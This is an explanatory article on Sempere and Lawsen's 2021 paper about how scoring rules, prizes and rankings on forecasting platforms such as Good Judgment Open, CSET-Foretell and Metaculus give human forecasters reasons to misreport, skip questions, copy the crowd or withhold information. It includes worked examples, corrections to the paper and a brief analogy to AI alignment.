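# Sempere and Lawsen's "Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms" and the incentive critique of forecasting platforms

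## What did Sempere and Lawsen argue, and what is a proper scoring rule?

A forecasting platform is a website where people, most of them unpaid, give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The platform combines their forecasts into a single number and publishes it. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (June 2021) that the scores, prizes and reputations at Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus gave forecasters reasons to do things other than forecast accurately. Their criticisms describe the platforms' rules as of 2021.

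### The platforms and the authors

Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research team that won a forecasting tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In 2021 the company picked its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users. CSET-Foretell was a pilot project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with questions on technology and security policy. According to CSET, it became part of INFER, a forecasting programme for the US government, in January 2022. RAND, a policy research organisation, later took over the programme and has since closed it. Users submitted about 200,000 forecasts in all, and a read-only archive keeps the accuracy rankings and the scored questions, with the crowd's combined forecast on each. Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell both ran on software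 from a firm called Cultivate Labs, so a flaw in that firm's scoring affected both. Metaculus, founded in 2015, has its own system and leans towards science and technology. It asks yes-or-no questions and also asks for probability distributions over numbers and dates.

It is easier to establish who was meant to use these forecasts in 2021 than who relied on them. Sempere and Lawsen write that the platforms had supplied probabilities on nuclear war, the course of the coronavirus pandemic, the 2020 US presidential election, conflict with China, global catastrophes and the pace of AI progress. CSET's *Future Indices* presented Foretell's data as a tool for policymakers, and The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) covered intelligence services' interest in the method. Sempere and Lawsen do not name any decision that depended on a forecast. Their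 argument requires only the weaker premise that the platforms want decision makers to act on the forecasts, which the platforms' own supporters say openly.

Sempere and Lawsen had both used forecasting platforms themselves. Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, belonged to Samotsvety, a team that won the CSET-Foretell competition with a relative score "around twice as good" as the runner-up's, according to a press account on his *Media mentions* page. Lawsen was at Kings Maths School in the United Kingdom and is apparently the author the paper describes as a top-50 Metaculus forecaster. He later became an adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to the introduction to *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*. He then worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy.

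### From forum post to paper

The argument first appeared in November 2020 as a short post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It described four problems: prizes for the top few places encourage extreme forecasts; competition discourages people from sharing what they know; forecasters do better by choosing easy questions; and on Metaculus they could climb the rankings by copying the crowd. The post also suggested remedies, such as awarding prizes by a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. It was almost all prose, with one formula and no proof. A developer at Cultivate Labs replied in the comments that he too "regularly" worried about perverse incentives from prizes, though he thought the firm's relative scores largely removed the advantage of choosing easy questions.

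A month later, in *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems*, Sempere (2020) sorted the problems using two terms from AI safety. His list was broader than the later paper's, and included self-fulfilling forecasts and the fees on the betting site PredictIt, which make small pricing errors unprofitable to correct.

The 2021 paper keeps the post's categories and adds six theorems, most of them short, and simulations of tournaments in which a forecaster tries to finish near the top. Unlike the post, it also shows that the score in use at Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell was not proper, so a forecaster could expect to do better by misreporting what she believed. This is the paper's most serious charge, and explaining why requires some definitions.

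### How a score can reward honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcome.

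Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening. If she says 80%, she expects a score of 0.04 with probability 0.8 and a score of 0.64 with probability 0.2:

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

If she says 90% in order to look decisive, she expects

0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.008 + 0.162 = 0.17

which is worse. The general pattern is easy to read off. For a belief *p* and a statement *q*, the expected Brier score works out to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can do nothing about the first term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The other is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score is a proper scoring rule.

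A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper, even if it rewards people who lean the right way. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, so that a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 80%, she expects to score 0.68 by saying so, 0.74 by saying 90%, and 0.80 by claiming to be certain. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. Someone who knows that the chance of a six is about 17% averages 0.72 under this rule by saying so, and 0.80 by saying 5%.

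The log score fixes this fault. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 0 scores minus infinity. The table compares the three rules for a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance.

| She says | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected payment equal to the probability of the outcome (higher is better) |
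|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. As Metaculus points out, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The points Metaculus awarded until late 2023, including at the time of the paper, were based on the log score and were proper. Sempere and Lawsen therefore criticize what happened to the points after a question closed and which questions people chose to answer.

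Counting how often a forecaster's favoured outcome comes true is a borderline case of a proper scoring rule. Someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely gets the same credit for saying 51%, 80% or 100%, so honesty neither raises nor lowers her score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against using this kind of accuracy as the main measure of AI forecasters, and recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration (whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time).

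Platforms rarely rank people on raw scores, because some questions are harder than others. Instead, they use a relative score, which compares a forecaster with the other forecasters or with the community prediction, the platform's combined forecast. On Metaculus, the community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Making a proper score relative keeps it proper as long as the forecaster cannot influence the number the platform subtracts. For example, subtracting a fixed crowd score from both 0.16 and 0.17 leaves 0.16 the better choice.

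The choice of comparison still matters because the crowd's combined forecast usually beats the average member of the crowd. A person who matches the community prediction breaks even against it but usually beats the average forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen switch between these two definitions of the relative Brier score, and some of their conclusions about copying depend on which one a platform uses.

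The researcher David Manheim wrote in a comment on the 2020 post that proper rules work as long as "people's ONLY incentive is to get a good score." A tournament that confers prestige for a brilliant result but no disgrace for a poor one breaks that condition, giving forecasters reason to gamble even under a proper rule. Much of the paper describes cases like this.

### Where the chain can break

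Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecasting system as a chain with three steps. Society has its own goals and sets up a platform to obtain accurate probabilities. The platform chooses a formula to measure accuracy. The forecasters then pursue whatever they find rewarding, which may not be a good score under that formula.

Each step can fail. During an Ebola outbreak, the most accurate forecast may not save the most lives, because people respond to forecasts, and an alarming number may prompt measures that a reassuring one would not. Sempere and Lawsen mention this gap between society's aim and the platform's but set it aside. A platform could also choose a formula that rewards a forecaster for misleading her rivals, whose errors improve her relative standing but make the combined forecast worse. Or the formula could be sound in principle but implemented incorrectly, in which case forecasters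 will optimize for the faulty version.

Sempere and Lawsen derive their two classes of failure from the last two steps. In a reward specification problem, forecasters state their true beliefs and pursue the score as intended, but the platform still ends up with worse information than it could have had. Examples include skipping hard questions, copying the crowd, and keeping useful information private. In a principal-agent problem, forecasters stop stating their true beliefs because they gain more by doing something else. The term comes from economics, where it describes an employer (the principal) whose employee (the agent) has different interests. The paper's example is a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster who commented on a question about antitrust suits against large technology firms. He wrote that a positive resolution would earn him a lot of points, while a negative one would probably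 take five years, by which time he would no longer care.

The line between reward specification problems and principal-agent problems is blurry. Sempere and Lawsen count it as a reward specification problem when a forecaster fills puppet accounts with bad predictions to look good by comparison, although those predictions plainly aren't anyone's beliefs. They count Good Judgment Open's improper score as a principal-agent problem, although a forecaster who exploits it is maximising exactly what the platform chose to measure, so the fault seems to lie in the specification. It is more useful to ask of each complaint whether forecasters still report the probabilities they believe. If they do, the platform can trust each forecast it receives and has to worry about which ones it is missing, whereas otherwise the forecasts it does receive are suspect.

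### The comparison with AI alignment

The word "alignment" in the title comes from AI safety, where it means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues divided the problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches the designers' real goals. Inner alignment means ensuring that, if the trained system develops goals of its own, they match that objective both during and outside training. Sempere and Lawsen liken reward specification problems to failures of outer alignment, and principal-agent problems to failures of inner alignment.

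Sempere and Lawsen claim only "partial similarities". Training shapes a machine-learning system from scratch, whereas human forecasters already have their own interests and the platform has merely "repurposed or incentivized" them, so they prefer the economists' term for the forecasters' side of the problem. The difference matters a good deal, because inner alignment is hard largely because nobody knows what goals training has produced, while forecasters are known to want money, rank or a good reputation.

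Sempere and Lawsen close by suggesting that methods from AI alignment might help repair forecasting incentives, and that forecasters might serve as a test case for alignment researchers because they are creative, competitive and quick to find loopholes. The authors reason that if people cannot yet design rewards that get honest and useful probabilities from other people, learning to do so would be good practice before attempting the harder case of machines more intelligent than humans. They propose no particular experiment. The idea seems most promising for outer alignment, where a platform could publish a new score and see how forecasters respond to it.

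### Incentives without cheating

Sempere and Lawsen think their critique largely holds even though, as they grant, most forecasters are hobbyists who want to be right and few will calculate how to exploit a scoring formula. They rely on Lagerros's (2019) essay *Unconscious Economics*, which argues that incentives work in three ways: people respond to them deliberately, people drift towards whatever has been rewarded before, and people who already happened to behave in the rewarded way get ahead. For example, if a video site pays by the view, video makers who naturally favour lurid titles will prosper even if nobody changes a title on purpose.

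In forecasting, drift occurs when people learn from a skewed score. Metaculus tells aspiring forecasters that scores give them "important feedback" on where to improve. A forecaster has no other way to learn what an 80% chance feels like, so a skewed score will skew her sense of 80%. Selection occurs through the leaderboard. When Good Judgment recruits from the top 2% under an improper score, some recruits will have ranked that high because the score favours their forecasting habits, and some better forecasters will miss out.

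Both mechanisms vary in strength. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who believes 80% but says 90% does worse on average, yet the event happens on four questions out of five, and each time her exaggeration earns her a better score. It would take roughly 250 such questions for the average loss to stand out clearly from luck. Feedback therefore corrects small errors slowly, even when the rule is proper, and a slightly improper rule would likewise take a long time to distort anyone's judgement. The reward for a large distortion shows up much sooner. Lagerros supports the general claim with everyday examples but no measurements. Sempere and Lawsen add a single Good Judgment Open question, about the prime minister of Thailand, on which the crowd's early forecasts look too high in the way the score would encourage. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect on any real platform is largely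 unknown.

### The paper's main claims

- The score that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used in 2021 was improper, and on some questions it rewarded a forecaster for stating a probability far above her belief.
- Prizes and titles for the top few places reward risky forecasts, above all in tournaments with few questions.
- Forecasters who want a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probability.
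- Scores that reward volume make it worthwhile to copy the community prediction, which then responds more slowly to news.
- Competition on relative scores discourages forecasters from sharing information.
- Part of the benefit that researchers found in extremizing (moving a probability closer to 0% or 100%) may have come from an improper score, though the authors guess that the effect is small.

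## When does a forecaster gain by stating a probability she does not believe?

In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell both used the Brier score, which is proper, but the way they averaged it over time made users' final scores improper. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and each day's standing forecast earns a Brier score. If a question was due to run for a year but ended after two weeks because the event happened, the sites divided the total by the two weeks elapsed, not the 52 planned. The forecasts standing in those two weeks therefore determined the whole score, but would have determined only a small fraction of it if the question had run the full year.

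### Early resolution

In Theorem 5, Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening in the first 2 weeks of a 52-week question and no chance after that. A forecaster who knows this states some probability *p* for two weeks and then, if the question is still open, switches to 0%.

If the event happens, the average covers only the first two weeks, and she scores (1 − *p*)². If it does not, she scores *p*² for 2 weeks and a perfect 0 for the other 50, which averages out at (2/52) × *p*². Her expected score is

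0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of *p* that makes this as low as possible:

*p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

The forecaster believes the probability is 10%, but she gets a better expected score by stating 74%. Her expected score is 0.026 if she states 74% and 0.081 if she states 10%, where lower is better.

The general form is simple. Let *t* be her true belief, *a* the weight her early forecast carries if the event happens, and *b* the weight it carries if the event does not happen. Her best report is

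*p* = *t*·*a* / (*t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*)

She should multiply her honest odds by *a*/*b*, so stating her true probability is best only when the two weights are equal. In the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2/52, so she multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 26 and gets 26 to 9, or 74%.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score would not remove the distortion. Weighting the two outcomes differently has the same effect on expected scores as changing their probabilities, so under any strictly proper rule the forecaster does best by reporting the changed probability. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, trace this result to a 1982 lemma by the statistician Dennis Lindley. They also point out that the distortion can be downward. If news can rule an event out early but cannot confirm it early, *b* exceeds *a* and the forecaster gains by stating a lower probability than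 she believes.

| True belief | When the event could happen | *a*/*b* | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | first 2 weeks of 52 | 26 | 74% |
| 60% | first half of the period | 2 | 75% |
| 1% | first day of two years | 730 | 88% |
| 1% | first day of 27 years | about 9,800 | 99% |

The 88% figure corrects an error in the paper. For a 1% belief and one day in two years, Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, and they add that forecasters might round this up to 100% because the sites accepted only whole percentages. They seem to have entered 1 in the formula instead of 0.01. For a 1% belief to produce a 99% report, the ratio would have to be roughly one day in 27 years, and questions on these sites rarely ran longer than two years. Reporting 88% is still a serious distortion of a 1% belief, and the paper's broader claim that the distortion has no upper limit short of certainty still holds, because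 the best report approaches 100% for any belief above zero as *a*/*b* grows.

The distortion disappears when a question can resolve only on a fixed date, as with most election questions. It is worst for questions about whether a leader will fall, a deal will be signed or a war will start, because these can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end.

### Did the flaw affect real forecasts?

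Sempere and Lawsen's one real case, the Thai question, was whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister before 23 April 2021, about six months away. They compare the crowd's curve with two benchmarks, and its shape matches neither, but a single question is suggestive evidence at most. One benchmark is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first occurrence from the time that has passed without one. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, so the rule gives about a 7% chance that he would leave within the period. But the rule doesn't account for news, and protesters in Bangkok were then demanding his resignation.

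There is much more data from Metaculus, but it makes the cause less clear. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions that could resolve only on a set date with 798 on which the event could happen early, using forecasts from 202 active users. On the fixed-date questions, the forecasts were close to the actual frequencies. On the others, they were too high. Where events happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was 79%, according to their fitted model. Averaging over elapsed time would produce this pattern, but Metaculus does not average that way.

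Hoga and Lehmann attribute the error to impatience. A forecaster who prefers points now to points later gives extra weight to early resolution, even if the platform does not. They acknowledge that a cognitive bias could look similar, but they think this unlikely because forecasters make the opposite error on questions that ask whether something will *not* happen. That argument is weak, since someone who simply overestimates the chance of upheaval would also err in opposite directions on the two kinds of question.

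Early forecasts can be high even when the scoring formula has no flaw, so the Thai curve cannot show that the formula caused this.

### What the flaw means for extremizing

The 60% row in the table is Sempere and Lawsen's example. A forecaster who believes 60% and says so expects a score of 0.168, but she can improve that to 0.150 by saying 75%. This is why Sempere and Lawsen are suspicious of extremizing, which the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the company, applied to its combined forecasts in IARPA's tournament.

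Sempere and Lawsen are unsure how much this matters. By Good Judgment's account, its best forecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team, so an undeserved advantage of 10% or 20% would not have changed the winner. Selection, training and teamwork also contributed to their accuracy. But a team that searches for the best-scoring algorithm will tend to find ones that exploit a faulty score.

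The effect is probably small for another reason too. Averaging scores over elapsed time rewards forecasters for raising the probability of anything that can happen early, but extremizing raises only forecasts above 50% and lowers those below it. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 15% on such a question loses points for misreporting and loses more for doing so in the wrong direction.

### The fix, and Good Judgment's reply

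The platform can fix this by averaging scores over the question's planned duration. If a question planned for 52 weeks resolves after two, the platform still divides by 52 and scores the remaining 50 weeks as zero. Both weights in the example are then 2/52, so 10% is again the best report. In effect, each day becomes a separate question whose weight the platform has fixed in advance.

In October 2016, Metaculus' notice *New scoring system* announced an overhaul that "fixes a concern with how early resolutions are treated". Metaculus still averages scores over a question's planned duration, which it calls "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen describe the same remedy as *not* truncating. Under this method, a forecaster who correctly expects an early event gets a small score for it, and enough new users complained that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ.

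When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company replied that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its Superforecasters use an in-house platform with a proper scoring rule. That answers the criticism for the forecasts the company sells, but not for its public site, Good Judgment Open, where it recruited forecasters. In its reply, the company relied on a paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy, *Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions*, which was unpublished then and still seems to be. It is unclear which averaging rule Good Judgment Open uses today.

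Researchers have relied on similar averages. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, list 22 earlier studies of forecasting skill, 19 of which averaged Brier scores over the days when a forecaster had an active forecast. They object that this lets people wait until a question becomes easy, and propose giving later days more weight. This weighting is proper if the number of days is fixed beforehand, but if early resolution can reduce that number, a forecaster can again gain by stating a probability she does not believe.

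### Prizes for the top few

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a prize for first place rewards exaggeration. Two people forecast one event, and the one with the better score wins the prize. The first believes the probability is 80%, and the second says 90%. If the first says 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

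People do compete this way. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, explained that he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions that ask for a probability distribution over a number. One forecaster, who knows the true distribution for every question, competes against 30 others. If she answers honestly, she reaches the top three in 13.46% of runs. Distorting her answer to one question raises that to 16.2%, and distorting two raises it to 17.3%. The difference between distorting one and two is small enough to be noise, and both figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many distortions tried. Thirty-one equally skilled players would each reach the top three 9.7%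 of the time, so perfect knowledge adds only about 4 percentage points, and distortion adds another 3 to 4.

In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful players were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100%. An honest forecast of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25. The extreme forecast receives a penalty of either 0 or 1, which is worse on average, but half the time it gives the player a lead that cautious rivals cannot match.

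More questions should reduce the effect of luck, but 30 were not enough to give the most accurate player the best chance of a top-five finish in Sempere and Lawsen's largest simulation. Among 100 players, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, and some less accurate players did so about 15% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen explain that those players accepted a lower average in exchange for more variance. The result points against a reply to the 2020 post from a Metaculus commenter, who wrote that more than 20 questions would probably make the chance of winning with extreme positions vanishingly small.

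The simulation's result is hard to reconcile with its set-up. One of the successful groups centred its forecasts up to one and a half standard deviations from the truth. A rough calculation from the log score suggests that such a forecaster should beat the perfect forecaster over 30 questions no more than about one time in ten. The simulation is a reason to doubt that 20 questions are always enough, but it would need replicating before anyone used it to set a threshold.

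### Prize lotteries

Platforms could avoid the problem by paying everyone in proportion to a proper score, but the Metaculus commenter noted that this legally counts as betting. The ticket lottery that Sempere and Lawsen suggest is an alternative. The Cultivate Labs developer who replied to Sempere's 2020 post said the firm had tried this and found it "somewhat helpful".

If a player's chance of winning is her tickets divided by everyone's tickets, the divisor changes with the outcome, so outcomes are again weighted unequally. Witkowski and colleagues avoid this by subtracting instead of dividing. With two players, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, which shifts by half the difference between their scores, where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. The forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% then wins with probability 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%.

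With two forecasters and one event, honesty raises a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly, and the better forecaster wins only slightly more than half the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy can do better in this case. They also prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best in every case unless it picks the winner partly at random. For many events, they run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize, provided that learning about one event would not change anyone's beliefs about another.

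Exaggeration can sometimes make a crowd's combined forecast more accurate. In a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite this model but reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging and can make use of honest reports.

### Metaculus's squared scores

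Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each forecaster's Peer scores, which compare her log scores with other people's, and divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains on Metaculus's behalf why it chose to square forecasters' total scores when dividing the prize pool. Paying in proportion to the plain total spread the money too thinly. On past tournaments, squaring would have given the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%. The previous system gave the best forecaster 41%. Squaring also leaves prizes unchanged when organisers add a question so easy that everyone gets it right. Sylvain lists five criteria, none of which is whether the prize rewards honest forecasts.

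Squaring a forecaster's total score can favour risk-taking. A forecaster with a sure total of +20 has a claim of 400 on the pool. If she instead gambles on even chances of +40 and −20, her average total falls to +10, but her average claim doubles to 800, because +40 gives a claim of 1,600 and the negative total counts as zero.

Metaculus answers that the method is "essentially proper" with enough independent questions, and the arithmetic supports this for a strong forecaster. If she expects +20 on each of 30 questions, her expected total is 600 and her claim is 360,000. If she takes the same gamble on one question, she ends with 620 or 560, and her average claim drops to 349,000. The gamble becomes less worthwhile as her score from other questions grows.

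This reassurance does not apply to every forecaster. Someone who expects to finish near zero has almost nothing to lose by gambling, however many questions there are. Peer scores sum to zero on every question, so a tournament will usually have plenty of such people. Related questions also weaken the argument, because one bold view can raise a forecaster's score on all of them at once, though Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated. Since June 2025, Metaculus has also not paid prizes below $50, which gives forecasters expecting small prizes another threshold to gamble towards.

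### Reputation

Titles can give forecasters the same incentive to gamble as prizes. In 2021, Superforecaster status required a rank in the top 2% and more than 100 forecasts. A forecaster just below the top 2% had the same reason to gamble as one in fourth place when there were three prizes. Awarding the prize money by lottery cannot fix this if forecasters value the standing that comes with a high rank more than the money.

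Forecasters can also choose which results to publicise. If all 31 players in the earlier five-question tournament are equally skilled, someone who enters ten such tournaments has about a 64% chance of finishing in the top three at least once, and can leave the other results off her CV. The perfect forecaster's chance is 76% if she is honest and 85% if she exaggerates. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though they concede that organisers might then have to offer more money to attract participants.

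## When can honest forecasters still leave the crowd worse informed?

A forecaster who always states her true belief still decides which questions to answer, whether to do her own research and whether to share what she finds. Sempere and Lawsen argue that the way platforms scored forecasters in 2021 gave her incentives to make each of these choices in ways that left the crowd worse informed.

### Picking questions

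Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier score, where lower is better, and a forecaster's average is 0.16. If she forecasts a question's true probability, *q*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*). This equals 0.16 when *q* is 20% or 80%, and it is higher everywhere in between. Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 1 therefore implies that she should skip every question in that range, even when she knows the exact probability. Their Theorem 2 gives a narrower range, between 40% and 60%, in which any forecast scores worse than 0.16 however the question resolves.

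The crowd's forecast can be much less accurate when she skips a question. If the crowd forecasts 40% and she knows the chance is 70%, her forecast has an expected score of 0.21 and the crowd's has 0.30. She could improve the combined forecast considerably, but doing so would make her own average worse.

A relative score fixes this case because it credits her with the difference of 0.09. But the expected credit for correcting a crowd is the square of its error, so she gains very little by correcting small errors. If the crowd says 5% and she knows the event cannot happen, she gains 0.05², or 0.0025. (Sempere and Lawsen give 0.00125 because they halve the square.) They report that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question. By their Theorem 3, a forecaster protecting an average of 0.05 should answer only questions where she expects to beat that average, which requires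 the crowd to be off by more than 22 percentage points. If the 0.05 comes from the 0 to 2 scale they used in their 2020 post, the threshold falls to about 16 points.

In the discussion under that post, Sempere cited a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The crowd put the probability at 3%. The difference between 3% and roughly zero matters for a disaster on that scale, but correcting the forecast would have improved a forecaster's score by just 0.0009.

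The log score rewards corrections to extreme probabilities more than the Brier score does. Under the log score, moving a forecast from 0.1% to a true 1% earns roughly as much as moving one from 50% to a true 58%. Under the Brier score, the second correction earns about 80 times as much as the first. Metaculus gives this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a reason for preferring log scores.

Ben Roesch, the Cultivate Labs developer who replied to the 2020 post, thought question picking was mostly harmless under relative scores. He wrote that these scores encourage people to choose questions where they can improve the combined forecast, "which is exactly what we want." They also reward people for being early, since points accumulate daily. Getting people to forecast at all had been a "much, much bigger problem" for his firm.

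His argument works if the site adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, because a gain of 0.0025 then raises a forecaster's total. Sempere and Lawsen accept this, noting that CSET-Foretell used totals. They also propose filling in the community median wherever a forecaster has not answered and averaging over all questions, which produces the same ranking as a total.

Using total scores does not solve the problem that forecasters have limited time. An hour spent on a question where the crowd is 20 points off earns 0.04, sixteen times the reward for moving a crowd forecast from 5% to 0%. Sempere proposed multiplying the scores on important questions, which he and others had tried on an experimental platform called Foretold. Lawsen added that a forecaster who checks the crowd's forecast and agrees with it earns nothing, even though her agreement makes it more robust against later bad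 forecasts. He also worried that users would learn to disagree for its own sake, and pointed out that people who think the crowd is very wrong are usually very wrong themselves.

Roesch gave no figures for participation, but his priority seems right for a small site, because forecasters who neglect the dam question leave its forecast at 3% when it should be 0%, while a question that nobody answers has no forecast.

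### Copying the crowd

According to Theorem 4, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question does better by entering the crowd's average than by leaving it blank. For example, if two other people have said 20% and 60%, she would enter 40%.

| Outcome | Her Brier score | The others' scores | The others' mean | Her advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.36 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
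| It does not happen | 0.16 | 0.04 and 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Her advantage is the same either way because it equals the variance of the other forecasts. Each lies 20 points from the average, so the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. Copying gives her a larger advantage when the other forecasters disagree more.

Equation 6 in the paper's proof mistakenly subtracts the Brier score of the average forecast instead of the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores. As printed, the equation gives the forecaster an advantage of exactly zero. The inequality on the next line is correct, though, and the theorem follows from it.

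The misprinted equation happens to describe a score measured against the community prediction. Under that score, a forecaster who copies the community prediction gets zero, the same as someone who never answered. Roesch seems to have meant this score when he called copying "moot", so his claim and Theorem 4 can both be right because they are about different scores.

The guarantee also depends on copying the mean forecast, while Metaculus publishes a median. Copying the median usually beats the forecasters' average score, but not always. If three people say 10%, 10% and 70% and the event happens, anyone who copies the median of 10% scores worse than the three do on average.

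Sempere and Lawsen worry that copied forecasts make the crowd forecast slow to respond to news. For example, ten people might study a question and forecast 40%, and thirty more might copy them. If news then moves the ten to 80% but the copiers don't update, the mean rises only to 50% and the median stays at 40%. Metaculus reduces this effect by giving recent forecasts more weight. Sempere and Lawsen also see a benefit in near-copying, because a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly may improve it, and gets a lot of practice.

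### Points for activity

On Metaculus in 2021, copying was an effective way to climb the main leaderboard. The scoring rewarded forecasting on many questions, and forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. Lawsen thought someone who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within months. He and Sempere checked the records of the top ten and found that at least one of them had done worse per question than the community prediction.

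Others had objected to Metaculus's points a few months earlier. Scott Alexander described the dispute in the March 2021 *Mantic Monday* post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had considered quoting Metaculus in his weekly coronavirus summaries, but the scoring discouraged him. He and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the scoring rule was proper, but complained that on many questions a user gained points even if she turned out to be as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on a single one.

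A scoring rule can be proper and still have this fault. If a site adds ten points to every forecast's score, the best number to enter stays the same. The bonus changes only whether answering is worthwhile, which properness doesn't address.

Metaculus's co-founder Anthony Aguirre defended the design in *A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule* (2021). As Alexander summarises the argument, Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it gives them a small reward for each one. A user who wants points without effort does best by entering the existing prediction, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Alexander found this only "a bit reassuring". A thousand people who all say 35.8% make a forecast look more certain than it is, and he still felt less inclined to take part when careful guesses earned less than spam. The defence also fails when circumstances change, because a thousand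 stale copies will hold the forecast at 35.8% when it should move.

Tournament prizes could reward forecasters for copying the crowd. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the median would have won its Trade Signal Tournament, with about 15% of the prize money, while "providing no value". A copier scored zero under the benchmark that tournaments used at that time, but most forecasters scored below zero, and the prize formula paid a share of the pool for a score of zero. Ten friends running copies of the bot would almost certainly have taken most of the pool.

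### Keeping information private

Any score that compares forecasters gives them a reason to withhold useful evidence. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". Sempere and Lawsen add that the effect compounds, because forecasters who share help those who don't, and the leaderboard gradually fills with people who keep quiet.

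Sempere and Lawsen report how often the top ten users commented on the questions they forecast. The rates run from 0.7% to 60%, and eight of the ten are under 20%. They think the rates would be higher without the incentive, but they give no comparison rates for lower-ranked users, or for the same ten people on questions with and without prizes. Writing a comment takes time, and people who forecast on a great many questions would not comment on most of them under any scoring rule. The forecaster's own account is better evidence than the percentages, though it comes from one person.

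Roesch replied that a forecaster's probability remains visible on his firm's sites, so she may write a misleading rationale but cannot hide a forecast that contradicts it. Sempere and Lawsen partly agree, since a forecast of 100% with a blank comment, from someone with a good record, shows everyone that she probably knows something. Other users can then move towards her number, but they still cannot check her evidence or tell whether they already have it.

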